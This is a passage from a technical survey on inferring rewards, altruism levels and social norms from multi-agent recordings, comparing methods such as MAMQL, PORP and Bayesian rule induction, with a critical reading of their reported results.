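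The inferred rewards matched the true ones less closely in a competitive task, where one agent heads for a landmark and an adversary tries to keep it away. Their average linear correlation with the true rewards was 0.694 and their average rank correlation was 0.721, compared with 0.445 and 0.538 for MA-GAIL. A linear correlation of 0.69 leaves about half the variation in the true reward unexplained. The rank correlation also differed greatly between the two agents, at 0.534 for the one heading for the landmark and 0.907 for the adversary.

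### Working backwards from the value of actions

Adversarial training is slow, because the program has to keep retraining the imitator as the score changes. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, replaced the contest with a single learning target for each agent. Their method, MAMQL, learns Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ), the long-run value to agent i of its own action, averaged over what the other agents are likely to do. The program looks for values under which the recorded actions would be likely choices. It then obtains the reward by subtraction:

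r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γ · E[Vᵢ(s′)]

An action's immediate reward is its total value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. This reward is still an average over the partners' actions. Another network converts it into a reward for each combination of actions, but the recordings constrain only the average, for the reasons given in the theory of noisy equilibria.

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three environments. In a grid world called Gems, each of two agents earns 1 point for a gem of its own colour and 6 for a purple gem, which it can collect only while its partner is also standing on a purple gem. The experts scored 14.42 each, MAMQL's agents 13.05 and MA-AIRL's 2.04. In Overcooked, the experts scored 24.3, MAMQL 13.23 and MA-AIRL 0.01. A version that inferred each agent's reward separately, ignoring the partner's actions, never completed a soup. At a simulated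 road junction with four cars, the experts averaged 1.72, MAMQL's cars 1.71 and MA-AIRL's −1.62, with a penalty of 4 for a collision.

Haynam and colleagues report that the mean squared error between MAMQL's inferred rewards and the true rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than with the other methods they tested. This is a relative improvement, so it does not show how close MAMQL came to the true rewards.

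A more recent study, *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the recovered rewards. It tests both methods and a new one of its own in a version of Gems, in Simple Spread, where two agents cover two landmarks, and in Simple Push, where an adversary tries to push another agent away from its goal. Each cell below gives the learned agents' true return, followed by the linear correlation between inferred and true reward.

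| Task | Experts' return | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −21.6 | −22.1; 0.64 | −28.1; −0.14 | −21.8; 0.94 |
| Simple Push, agent with the goal | −7.2 | −7.9; 0.58 | −7.4; 0.00 | −7.3; 0.85 |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.72 | −0.04; 0.18 | 0.47; 0.08 | 0.59; 0.56 |
| Gems | 3.6 | 0.5; 0.23 | 2.6; 0.14 | 3.0; 0.71 |

In Simple Push, MAMQL's agent came closer to the expert's return than MA-AIRL's did, yet its inferred reward did not correlate with the true one. In Gems, agents cooperated on purple gems in half the recorded episodes and collected their own gems in the other half. MAMQL reproduced that mixture closely, but its inferred reward was again poor. MA-AIRL's agents never collected a purple gem. Checking only how well the imitators behaved would not have revealed the problem with MAMQL's reward in either environment.

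Zhang and colleagues tuned all three methods, but they had an interest in their own doing best. Shaping alone can produce a low correlation. MA-UITD assumes that the reward depends only on the state an agent arrives in, which rules out most shaping and may account for part of its lead. But a reward used with new partners must be free of shaping, so the correlation is a relevant test.

Zhang and colleagues then applied MA-UITD to recordings of mice that had to reach the same zone together to get food or drink. In the five pairs they analysed, the mouse that followed seemed to value being near its partner more than the leader did. The finding is plausible, but it cannot be checked against a true reward, and neither can the findings of any study of people.

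### Partners who do not know each other's goals

Wu and colleagues designed MIRL-ToM for demonstrators who are working together for the first time and have to find out what their partners want. Most methods assume instead that the demonstrators have settled into an equilibrium and can predict one another. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others believe and want.

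The analyst first writes a short list of profiles, which are simple reward functions that a teammate might have, such as one that concentrates on the task and one that concentrates on helping. For each recording, the program reconstructs what one agent would have believed about the other at each step:

new belief in a profile ∝ old belief × probability of the observed action under that profile

If an action is three times as likely under the task-focused profile as under the helpful one, seeing that action triples the odds of the task-focused profile. In the second phase, the program infers each agent's reward separately by matching feature counts, as it would for a lone demonstrator, while simulating the partner according to those changing beliefs.

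Wu and colleagues tested the method in a search-and-rescue task in which two agents, a Medic and an Explorer, have to evacuate each victim together. They used 16 recordings of 25 steps. The Medic's true reward puts a weight of 0.63 on evacuating victims and 0.03 on waiting, but the program inferred 0.26 to 0.28 for evacuating and 0.23 to 0.26 for waiting. It made much the same mistake when it had a perfect model of the Explorer, so wrong beliefs about the partner were not the cause. A Medic who cares about evacuations spends a lot of time waiting for the Explorer, so the two motives are hard to tell apart from the recordings. The inferred rewards still produced similar behaviour, with about 2.6 evacuations per run compared with 2.9 under the true rewards.

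The Explorer's reward includes a weight on being near a Medic who has called for help, which is close to a social preference. The true weight was 0.25. The program estimated it as 0.01 with a perfect model of the Medic, 0.62 when the list of profiles contained the true one, its opposite and random behaviour, and 0.26 when the list contained random, task-focused and helpful profiles. Part of this spread could be chance, since there were so few recordings, but an analyst who did not know the true value would have had no reason to prefer 0.26.

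When Wu and colleagues made the program assume that each partner had the opposite of its real goals, the estimates never converged. This failure is a useful warning that the model of the partner is badly wrong. The method did better in the case where it was most needed, when the demonstrators started out ignorant of each other's goals and learned during the task. The inferred rewards still reproduced the demonstrators' behaviour about as closely as two sets of runs with identical rewards resemble each other.

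### Weighing rewards by their plausibility

None of these methods separates what agents want for themselves from their concern for others. Villin and Dimitrakakis built two Bayesian methods that do. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which is how plausible each possible answer is before seeing any data, and updates it with the recordings to get a posterior. Here, an answer consists of an intrinsic reward and an altruism level for every agent. Because an agent keeps both when it changes partners, the methods can combine recordings from several groups.

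The direct reward posterior (DRP) judges a candidate answer by how likely it makes the recorded actions:

posterior of R ∝ prior of R × probability of the recorded actions if every group plays the equilibrium for R

The equilibrium is the quantal response equilibrium. The program averages over possible values of β, which measures how reliably the agents choose, so it does not need the true value as an input. It cannot try every candidate answer, so it moves between them in small steps and collects the ones it visits. Each step heads towards more plausible answers, with some random noise added. The drawback is that every step requires solving for a new equilibrium in every group.

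The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) avoids this by working in two stages. The program first estimates each group's policies from the recordings, without considering rewards at all. It then scores each candidate reward by how sensible those policies would be for agents who had it:

plausibility of R ∝ prior of R × exp(−c · gap)

The constant c sets how strictly the analyst expects the agents to behave well by their own standards. For the gap, Villin and Dimitrakakis recommend what they call the policy stability gap (PSG):

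gap = maxᵢ Σₛ KL( πᵢ(· | s) ‖ σᵢ(· | s) )

Here πᵢ is agent i's estimated policy and σᵢ is its soft response. The soft response is the set of action probabilities that the equilibrium formula gives when the program computes each action's value from all agents' current policies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only if they are the same.

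Cook A, for example, passes onions 55 per cent of the time beside B and 27 per cent beside C. If A has an altruism level of 0.6, the soft responses are exactly those two figures, so the gap is zero. If A instead has a taste for passing and no altruism, the soft response is 55 per cent beside both partners, which matches A's behaviour with B but leaves a gap of 0.16 with C. With c at 20, the second explanation becomes about 25 times less plausible than the first. If the recordings only show A beside B, both explanations have a gap of zero.

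The policies stay fixed while the program varies the rewards, so it never has to solve for an equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis report average running times of 384 seconds for this version of PORP and 6,200 seconds for DRP on the random games described below.

### Recovering altruism in random games

To test the methods, Villin and Dimitrakakis generated games at random, each with three players, 512 states and five actions. They gave each agent an altruism level drawn from the range −5 to 5 and an intrinsic reward of 1 for some randomly chosen state–action pairs and 0 for the rest. There were four agents, so they could form four different groups of three. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or split evenly among the four. The table gives the error in the inferred altruism levels, averaged over ten runs, on a scale where random guessing scores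 1.

| Method | Recordings from four groups | Recordings from one group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP with the policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| PORP with a best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

The best-response gap adapts the Nash imitation gap to agents who sometimes err. It is slower to compute and worked far less well.

The scores can make the methods look more accurate than they are, because the errors are squared and compared with random guessing. If random guessing means drawing a number evenly from −5 to 5, an analyst who answered "indifferent" for every agent would score 0.5. MAMQL and MA-AIRL did worse than that, and PORP with one group did only modestly better. The best score, 0.024, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in the altruism level, which is small enough to tell a spiteful agent from a generous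 one, though mild concern could still be mistaken for indifference.

Comparing 0.024 with 0.855 overstates PORP's advantage over MAMQL. Villin and Dimitrakakis added altruism levels to the reward models of MAMQL and MA-AIRL and supplied the true β, but did not extend either method to several groups. The like-for-like comparison uses PORP's score of 0.352 in the right-hand column. More than half of PORP's improvement over MAMQL came from the algorithm, and most of the rest came from the variety of partners. Nobody has yet shown how MAMQL would perform with the same variety.

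DRP's result is harder to reconcile with the theory. DRP reached 0.059 with a single group, though the theorem relies on observing each agent in two groups. However, the theorem covers every possible reward function, and these rewards were limited to values between 0 and 1. The program had that limit built in, along with a prior that favoured certain rewards. DRP also assumes the equilibrium that Villin and Dimitrakakis used to generate the recordings. Such knowledge can probably make up in part for the lack of a second group, but an analyst of real behaviour would rarely have it.

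DRP lost its advantage in a second set of games, which had 16 states and four players drawn from six agents. Its estimates got worse as the number of recordings grew, which Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute to the difficulty of fitting equilibria to larger datasets. PORP with the policy stability gap stayed reliable, and as few as five groups removed much of the ambiguity. Adding more groups involved a trade-off, because the number of recordings was fixed and each group therefore had fewer.

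In further tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that inference became difficult when the agents acted almost at random and when they hardly ever erred. A wrong prior about β did little harm, but the prior on rewards mattered much more. When it was nearly uniform, and so hardly favoured any rewards over others, the estimated intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. The theorem guarantees recovery without an informative prior, but only with unlimited data.

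### A partner with a chosen altruism level

Separating altruism from intrinsic rewards lets a designer build an agent with a different altruism level from any in the recordings. The designer takes the inferred intrinsic rewards of two cooks, r̂₁ and r̂₂, and replaces the first cook with an artificial partner that maximises

r̂₁ + λ · r̂₂

for any chosen λ. At λ = 1 this is a team reward that the designer has inferred from behaviour, without having to write it.

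Villin and Dimitrakakis tried this in a small kitchen with 3,420 states and three chefs, two of whom work each shift. One chef gets a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. All are slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, and they can block each other's access to the pot. Each method received 1,000 recordings, from one pair of chefs or from all three pairs. The researchers then replaced one chef with an artificial partner, varied its altruism level from −8 to 8, and measured how much true reward the remaining chef earned. They compared this with the result for an ideal partner built from the true rewards. In effect, the ideal partner has a reward specified by hand by a designer who knows exactly what the chefs want.

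| Method | Error in the chef's reward | Error in the inferred intrinsic rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PORP with the policy stability gap, three pairs | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| The same, one pair | 0.330 | 0.225 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.450 | 0.330 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.548 | – |

With recordings from all three pairs, the artificial partner affected the chef almost exactly as the ideal partner did across the whole range of altruism levels, even though it had learned only from mildly hostile chefs. Behaviour cloning did worst on this measure because a clone has no altruism level to adjust, so it repeats the hostile behaviour.

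With MAMQL's rewards, raising the partner's altruism level did not make the chef better off, and sometimes made the chef worse off. The onion example shows how this can happen. Cook A passes onions to B out of concern for B, although each pass lowers A's own reward by 1. An analyst who has seen only that pair may infer that A enjoys passing and gains a net 0.2 each time. Suppose an artificial partner then replaces B. It can fetch its own onions, which is worth 0.5 more to the partner itself, or wait at the pot so that A has to pass them. At an altruism level of λ = 0, it fetches. At λ = 3, it waits, because it values A's supposed enjoyment at 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 it would gain by fetching. A then loses 1 on each onion. Under the true rewards, no positive altruism level would make the partner wait.

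Spite can be misread in the same way. A chef who blocks the pot to annoy a colleague may look like someone who likes standing there, and a partner built to be considerate would then leave the pot to that chef. Raising λ to make the partner more altruistic only makes it serve the misread preference more faithfully. To correct r̂₂, a designer would do better to record the chef with a different colleague.

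The kitchen is a stronger test of intrinsic rewards than of altruism levels, because all the chefs had altruism levels close to zero, while the program allowed anything from −5 to 5. The errors in altruism were small for every method, at 0.008 for PORP with three pairs and 0.080 for MAMQL. But if random guessing again means an even draw from −5 to 5, answering zero for every chef would give an error of about 0.003, lower than either. This does not weaken the main result, since the designer discards the chefs' altruism levels.

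The test also made the chef easier to help than the recorded chefs were. When the artificial partner arrived, the remaining chef stopped being antisocial and pursued its own intrinsic reward, responding as well as it could to the partner. A person with a grudge might instead keep blocking the pot.

In both experiments the agents met all the assumptions of the altruism model, including that they play a quantal response equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that their gap functions may not capture how people are irrational. The test was slightly harder for the other methods, because Yu and colleagues and Haynam and colleagues recorded agents that had learned by reinforcement and may not have reached the equilibrium the methods assume. Haynam and colleagues still name the lack of human demonstrators as a limitation.

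Environment size is a more immediate obstacle. PORP stores a table with a number for every state and action and must be given the transition rules, and Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the largest kitchen that fit in their graphics card's memory. The orchard with two harvesters, an 8-by-8 grid and 16 apples has more than 260 million states. MA-AIRL and MAMQL use neural networks and can handle environments of that size, but they don't reliably separate altruism from intrinsic rewards. A method that handles large environments and reliably separates altruism from intrinsic rewards would need to replace PORP's tables with networks and still learn from several groups, which Villin and Dimitrakakis leave to future work.

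## Simulations of agents that infer rules by watching others

Social preferences can differ from person to person, so an analyst studying three cooks has to estimate a separate weight for each. A norm is shared by the whole group, so everyone who follows it provides evidence for the same rule. For example, a newcomer who sees three harvesters walk around the same patch of apples has three pieces of evidence that the patch is off limits.

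An observer can infer an agent's concern for others from how its behaviour changes from partner to partner, and can infer a rule when agents pass up something they want. Noticing that agents have passed something up requires already knowing what they want, so methods for inferring rules tend to take the agents' rewards as given and look for a rule that restricts how agents pursue them.

### Norms inside a Markov game

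*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) formalises this idea as a norm-augmented Markov game, which adds beliefs and a violation cost to each agent in an ordinary Markov game. The beliefs are the probabilities the agent assigns to everyone in the group following a given norm nearly all the time. The violation cost is how averse the agent is to breaking a norm it believes in.

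A norm ν (nu) is a function that takes an agent's history h and returns 1 if the agent has just broken the norm and 0 if it has not. Agent i acts on the reward

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h)

where Rᵢ is its ordinary reward, the sum runs over all possible norms, P(ν) is the agent's belief in a norm and C(ν) the cost of breaking it. In the experiments an apple is worth 1, each action costs 0.01 and breaking a ban costs 1. An agent that is certain of a ban on an apple therefore loses 0.01 by taking it. An agent that is only 60 per cent sure would gain 0.39.

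A set of norms is stable if all agents firmly believe in it and none gains by deviating. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that high enough violation costs guarantee this. A designer can write such costs into a machine, but an analyst studying people would also have to find out what their violation costs are.

The test environment combines several Melting Pot games. Apples regrow as they do in Commons Harvest, but regrowth slows when a nearby river fills with dirt, so some agent has to spend time cleaning it. Coloured areas mark each agent's territory but don't physically keep others out. Agents also look like cleaners, farmers or "egalitarians", so a rule can apply to only one role.

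### Bans, duties and planning

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write norms as logical rules of two types. A prohibition bars certain actions if they would have a particular effect. For example, an agent must not move to a cell that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, when more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

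An agent normally plans to collect as much reward as it can, counting any ban it would break against the plan. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to finding the most efficient way to reach the required goal while still respecting the bans. If several obligations arise, it handles them in order. Splitting the problem keeps planning manageable, but an agent collecting apples ignores obligations that its actions might trigger later.

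The agents use a discount factor of 0.9, low enough that a lone harvester strips the four-spot patch, so they probably have little selfish reason to conserve apples.

Agents that are unsure which norms exist can decide which to obey by thresholding or sampling. With thresholding, an agent obeys every norm it thinks is at least 95% likely to exist and ignores the rest. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys those for 10 or 15 steps, and draws again, so it sometimes tries out norms it is unsure about.

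### How belief in a rule grows

The learner assumes that the other agents plan as it does and that they know the norms for certain. The second assumption is false whenever there are other newcomers, but it spares the learner from having to work out what everyone else believes. For each possible norm, it then compares how likely an observed action would be with and without that norm:

new odds = old odds × P(action | norm) / P(action | no norm)

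The probabilities come from the same formula as in a quantal response equilibrium, with β = 1.

The learner starts with a belief of 0.05 in every norm, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose it sees a farmer walk around an apple in the cleaner's territory, and that such a detour is three times as likely if there is a ban. The odds rise to 3 to 19, a belief of 0.14. Four more detours raise the belief to 0.32, 0.59, 0.81 and 0.93. After the sixth, it is 0.97, and the learner starts to obey the ban. The result is the same whether one agent took all six detours or three agents took two each.

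A detour is stronger evidence of a ban when the direct path was more tempting. If the apple was very attractive and the ban adds a penalty of 1 for taking it, a detour multiplies the odds of a ban by nearly 2.7, so again six detours are enough. If the farmer had no reason to take the direct path, the detour multiplies the odds by barely more than 1. Taking a very tempting apple is weak evidence against the ban, since an agent might do that even if the ban existed, but breaking the ban for no benefit is strong evidence that there is none.

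Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated 68 possible norms by combining a few conditions and numerical thresholds. Any subset could be in force, which makes about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations. Since no program could check them all, the learner updates its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one.

### Five rules in 300 steps

In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents were certain of up to five norms, including a ban on taking apples from other agents' territory, a cleaner's duty to clean and a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The researchers ran each condition 13 times and counted a norm as accepted if the learner's belief in it reached 0.95. Recall is the share of practised norms that the learner accepted, and precision is the share of accepted norms that the experienced agents practised.

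| Part of the episode seen | One norm practised: recall; precision | Five norms practised: recall; precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.09; 0.15 | 0.25; 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.40; 0.08 | 0.57; 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.54; 0.06 | 0.79; 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.57; 0.06 | 0.83; 0.32 |

With five norms in force, the learner eventually accepted about four of them, along with roughly nine others that nobody was following. Further observation helped it find the real norms but also made it accept more false ones. It accepted roughly 9 to 12 false norms whether the group practised one norm or five, so much of the difference in precision between the two columns comes from the number of real norms there were to find.

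The learner's belief in the farmer's duty to pay reached only about 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed to catch up in time, so the learner tended to conclude wrongly that the duty did not exist.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast these 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms by trial and error. The comparison favours their method, because their learner starts with a model of the environment, knowledge of what the other agents want and a list of possible rules that includes the right ones, all of which an agent learning by trial and error lacks.

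### Why the learner accepts too many rules

The learner inferred some false norms from regularities that had other causes. For example, the experienced agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never became more than 55 per cent dirty, and the learner concluded that nobody was allowed to move when it was dirtier than that.

Other errors came from judging overlapping rules one at a time. Suppose a cleaner cleans the river six times, always when more than 40 per cent of it is dirty. That fits a duty to clean at 30 per cent and a duty to clean at 40 per cent equally well. If either duty makes each cleaning three times as likely, separate updates raise the probability of each duty to 97 per cent. A joint update accounts for the fact that one duty is enough to explain all six cleanings. It gives a 99 per cent probability that at least one duty exists, but only about 51 per cent for each. To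 tell them apart, the learner would need to see what the cleaner does when 35 per cent of the river is dirty.

The precision figures overstate the harm from overlapping rules. The cleaner's real duty has a threshold of 30 per cent and implies six others on the list, with thresholds from 35 to 60 per cent, so a learner that accepts all seven behaves just like one that accepts only the real duty. The false ban on moving is more serious, because an agent that obeyed it could not walk to the river when it most needed cleaning.

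*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applied the same kind of rule induction to medical data and warned that the method can produce useless or irrational norms. It used adaptive learning rates and momentum to change how quickly beliefs update. These changes may make learning steadier, but they would not by themselves make the learner consider overlapping rules together.

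### Groups that keep, lose and invent rules

In the second experiment, when the three experienced agents practised all five norms, the group's total reward kept rising throughout the episode and few fields dried out. With no norms, fields dried out quickly and total reward was lower. The duty to clean mattered most. Bans on picking apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because the apples saved roughly balanced the apples given up.

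This result shows that the five norms, which the researchers had chosen by hand, were good for the group. Only one of the four agents was learning. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not train agents on a team reward in the same environment, so the experiment cannot show whether a group does better by learning norms or by sharing a reward.

In the third experiment, six agents had limited lifespans. When an agent died, a newcomer with the same role and a belief of 0.05 in every norm took its place. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn it from five others at once. The group gradually forgot all the duties, even with lifespans of 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from.

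Sampling probably made this worse. The agents redrew their norms every 10 steps and abandoned a duty if the new draw left it out. If a duty takes two draws to fulfil, an agent that is 60 per cent sure of it will fulfil it only 36 per cent of the time, because both draws must include it. Other agents then see the duty done less often than they expect and become less sure of it themselves.

The fourth experiment started with three learners and no established norms. The agents came to agree on some rules by trying them out and watching one another, without any punishment. Many of these rules were useless. Bans on moving when the river was very dirty arose in what appears to be 8 of the 13 runs, and a ban on moving while facing east in 6. One useful rule, that egalitarians should clean the river, was as common as the most frequent useless ones. Bad rules could hold as firmly as good ones because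 the agents disliked breaking any rule they believed in.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) distinguishes important rules, which materially benefit others when an agent obeys them, from useless ones, which researchers call "silly". Silly rules can still help a group because they give members frequent, harmless chances to see whether others enforce rules at all. The paper proves that groups with more silly rules get higher payoffs if following those rules does not itself lower payoffs, and it reports simulations in which following and enforcing them does.

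*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) found a similar benefit in a foraging game. Some berries were poisonous, but the harm came so late that agents struggled to connect it with what they had eaten. A taboo on those berries helped because punishment came at once. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made agents learn to enforce and obey taboos faster and more reliably, with better results in the middle stages of training. The second taboo helped by giving agents practice in punishing. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents did not punish anyone, so their ban on facing east probably brought the group no such advantage.

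### Earlier routes: formulas, constraints and punishments

Kasenberg and Scheutz had already inferred explicit rules from behaviour in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). Temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so it can express rules such as "whenever the river is dirty, eventually clean it". Software engineers had used similar methods to find rules that describe how predictable programs run, and Kasenberg and Scheutz adapted the search to agents in environments with an element of chance. They scored candidate formulas by a violation cost, which measures how badly behaviour breaks a formula.

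This approach can build new formulas, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan choose from a fixed list. However, the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) continues this work with queries that distinguish between candidate specifications. For the two cleaning duties above, a good query would be whether a river that is 35 per cent dirty needs cleaning.

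Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers limits on behaviour without expressing them in logic. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it as using recordings of experts' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they respect. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the framework to Malik and colleagues (2021) and notes that it assumes the analyst already has the reward function.

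The inference relies on what the experts could have done but did not. Suppose the known reward predicts that a fifth of all journeys would cross a certain cell, but none of 20 recorded journeys does. If the cell is treated as forbidden, the probability of those journeys is spread over the remaining routes, so each recorded journey becomes 1.25 times as likely, and all 20 together about 87 times as likely. For a corner cell that only one journey in a hundred would cross, the 20 journeys together become only about 1.2 times as likely. The analyst sets how large this increase must be for a cell to be declared forbidden.

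Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, dropped the assumption that the reward is known. Their program receives a mixture of journeys by two types of traveller, one that likes grass and one that likes rocks, neither of which may enter water. It sorts the journeys by type, estimates what each type likes, and marks cells as forbidden where doing so makes the full set of journeys more likely. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

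On a grid of 25 cells, the program's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. If each cell is either forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 corresponds to less than one wrong cell per grid, and 0.25 to about six. But separating the two types of traveller seems to have contributed little to the program's accuracy. In another test with 50 sets of recordings, the error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 when the program treated all travellers as one type, a difference much smaller than the variation between sets.

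Like the learner by the river, the program declared some ordinary cells forbidden because nobody had gone there. It can also miss a real rule after a single violation, because it considers banning only cells that no traveller entered. That may be acceptable for walls and water, but people sometimes break norms. Another recent study, *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), infers the constraints of an unfamiliar robot partner to work with it. For that purpose, it may not matter whether the partner cannot do something or is not allowed to, but a newcomer trying to learn a norm needs to know, because a partner's physical limits do not apply to anyone else.

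In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a beam to zap one another and a shared public record. The record lists every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, what it saw just before, and whether it fired. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict what the group would punish. The agent receives a small extra reward for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not.

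In one game, agents plant berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if the group settles on one. Half the agents prefer red and half green. Over 20 training runs, groups with the classifier planted more of a single colour than groups without it, and earned more on average. Agents in both kinds of group zapped each other about equally often, so the gain came from whom they zapped and when. Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred, because the classifier strengthens whatever pattern of punishment arises early in training.

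Agents did better with access to the whole group's punishments. In a second game, where agents had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up, those that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did worse than those with the full record, but better than those with no classifier. The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, the group's returns rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once agents stopped offending, the classifier may have run out of examples and forgotten what was forbidden.

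These agents also used the beam to compete for berries, as the harvesters of Perolat and colleagues did. A classifier trained on every zap learns what gets an agent zapped, which may include being a rival. The norms arose during training, so there was no true rule to compare the classifier with. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does have a true rule, which it hides from language models to test whether they can work it out from public sanctions.

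### Whether a reward can capture a norm

A common objection to using inverse reinforcement learning to learn norms is that it treats everything people regularly do as something they value. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, raises this objection to a method by Scheutz and Little that derives obligations from an inferred reward. Shoppers regularly pay for the items they take, and people going to the tenth floor regularly take the lift, but only paying is a norm. Alcaraz argues that if taking the lift counted as a norm, every choice of the better option might count too, and anything less than the best would be forbidden.

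There is, however, some evidence that inverse reinforcement learning can recover a norm. In *Norm Inference in Social Dilemmas*, a 2021/22 master's thesis, Biancacci applied the method to an apple orchard with a wall down the middle and one agent on each side. The demonstrators gathered apples only in their own half. A new agent trained on the inferred reward soon stopped taking apples from the other half, so the reward did contain the norm.

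To extract the norm, Biancacci inferred a second reward from an agent that gathered apples everywhere, and subtracted one reward from the other. The differences tended to be larger in the forbidden half. When a classifier trained on these differences warned a randomly moving agent, the agent broke the norm much less often. But the demonstrators never crossed the wall, so the recordings could not show whether crossing was forbidden or just pointless. Biancacci accepted either answer as correct when scoring the classifier. The lift example has the same problem. The subtraction only works if the analyst has a comparable agent that does not follow the norm.

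Explicit rules offer a partial reply. A learner like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's first predicts what people would do out of self-interest, and only behaviour that departs from this prediction counts for much. Suppose the learner expects people to take the lift 95 per cent of the time with no rule and 98 per cent if a rule required it. Seeing six lift rides would raise the probability it assigns to the rule only from 0.05 to 0.06. A shopper who pays when nobody is watching provides much stronger evidence of a rule, because paying means giving up money.

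The reply depends on the learner predicting self-interested behaviour well. If it expects people to take the stairs one time in twenty but they never do, each lift ride slightly raises its belief in a duty to take the lift. After 100 rides, that belief is above one half. In the simulations, the experienced agents always chose the action that looked best to them, while the learner assumed that they would sometimes err. It may therefore have mistaken their consistency for obedience to norms and inferred more false ones. A learner can also infer false norms if it misjudges what people want. If it thinks everybody likes apples, a harvester who dislikes them will seem to be following a ban.

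Explicit rules also have practical advantages. An agent can apply a ban it has learned to a new goal, whereas with a reward that mixes the norm with the old goal, it must first separate the two. People can also read the rules, so a designer who sees a mistaken one, such as "do not move while facing east", can delete it. The same mistake would be very hard to find in a neural network's reward.

The drawback is that somebody must supply the possible rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could propose them or translate written rules into logic, but in their experiments they wrote the conditions used to build the list of 68 rules and set the rewards and the penalties for violations. The agents learned from behaviour only which of those rules applied.

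## An experiment with human players in a cooking game

Researchers who study people have no true reward to check their results against, so they check whether an inferred reward reproduces people's behaviour and predicts it in other settings. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) inferred rewards from the play of 300 adults in a version of Overcooked. They wanted to know whether an artificial agent could learn how generous a community is by observing its members, as a child does, and then show the same generosity in a new task.

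### An unequal kitchen

Each cook had a separate score, instead of the shared score used in the usual game, and earned 10 points for each soup they delivered. Each worked alone in one half of the kitchen. The onions were close to the stove on the left side and much further away on the right. The cook on the left could put an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves. This spared the other cook a long walk but used up time that the cook on the left could have spent making soup.

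The participants were US residents, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino group to share more, because earlier work had described Latino culture as more collectivist. Each person played three 60-second rounds with a bot that the researchers presented as another player. In rounds 1 and 3, the participant had the easier left side, and the bot called for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed. In round 2, they swapped sides, and the bot left onions on the bridge for a randomly chosen half of the participants but never shared with the rest.

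In round 1, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21). Group membership accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing.

Men also shared more than women, and Oliveira and colleagues report that this gap was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino group but 22 per cent of the White group. If the two-to-one ratio holds after adjusting for both gender and cultural group, the different proportions of men explain about a third of the raw difference between the groups. The Latino group still shared significantly more when the researchers controlled for gender, age and political views. However,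 they do not describe adjusting for these factors in the recordings they used to infer rewards, so the difference between the two groups' inferred rewards may partly reflect gender.

### One reward for each group

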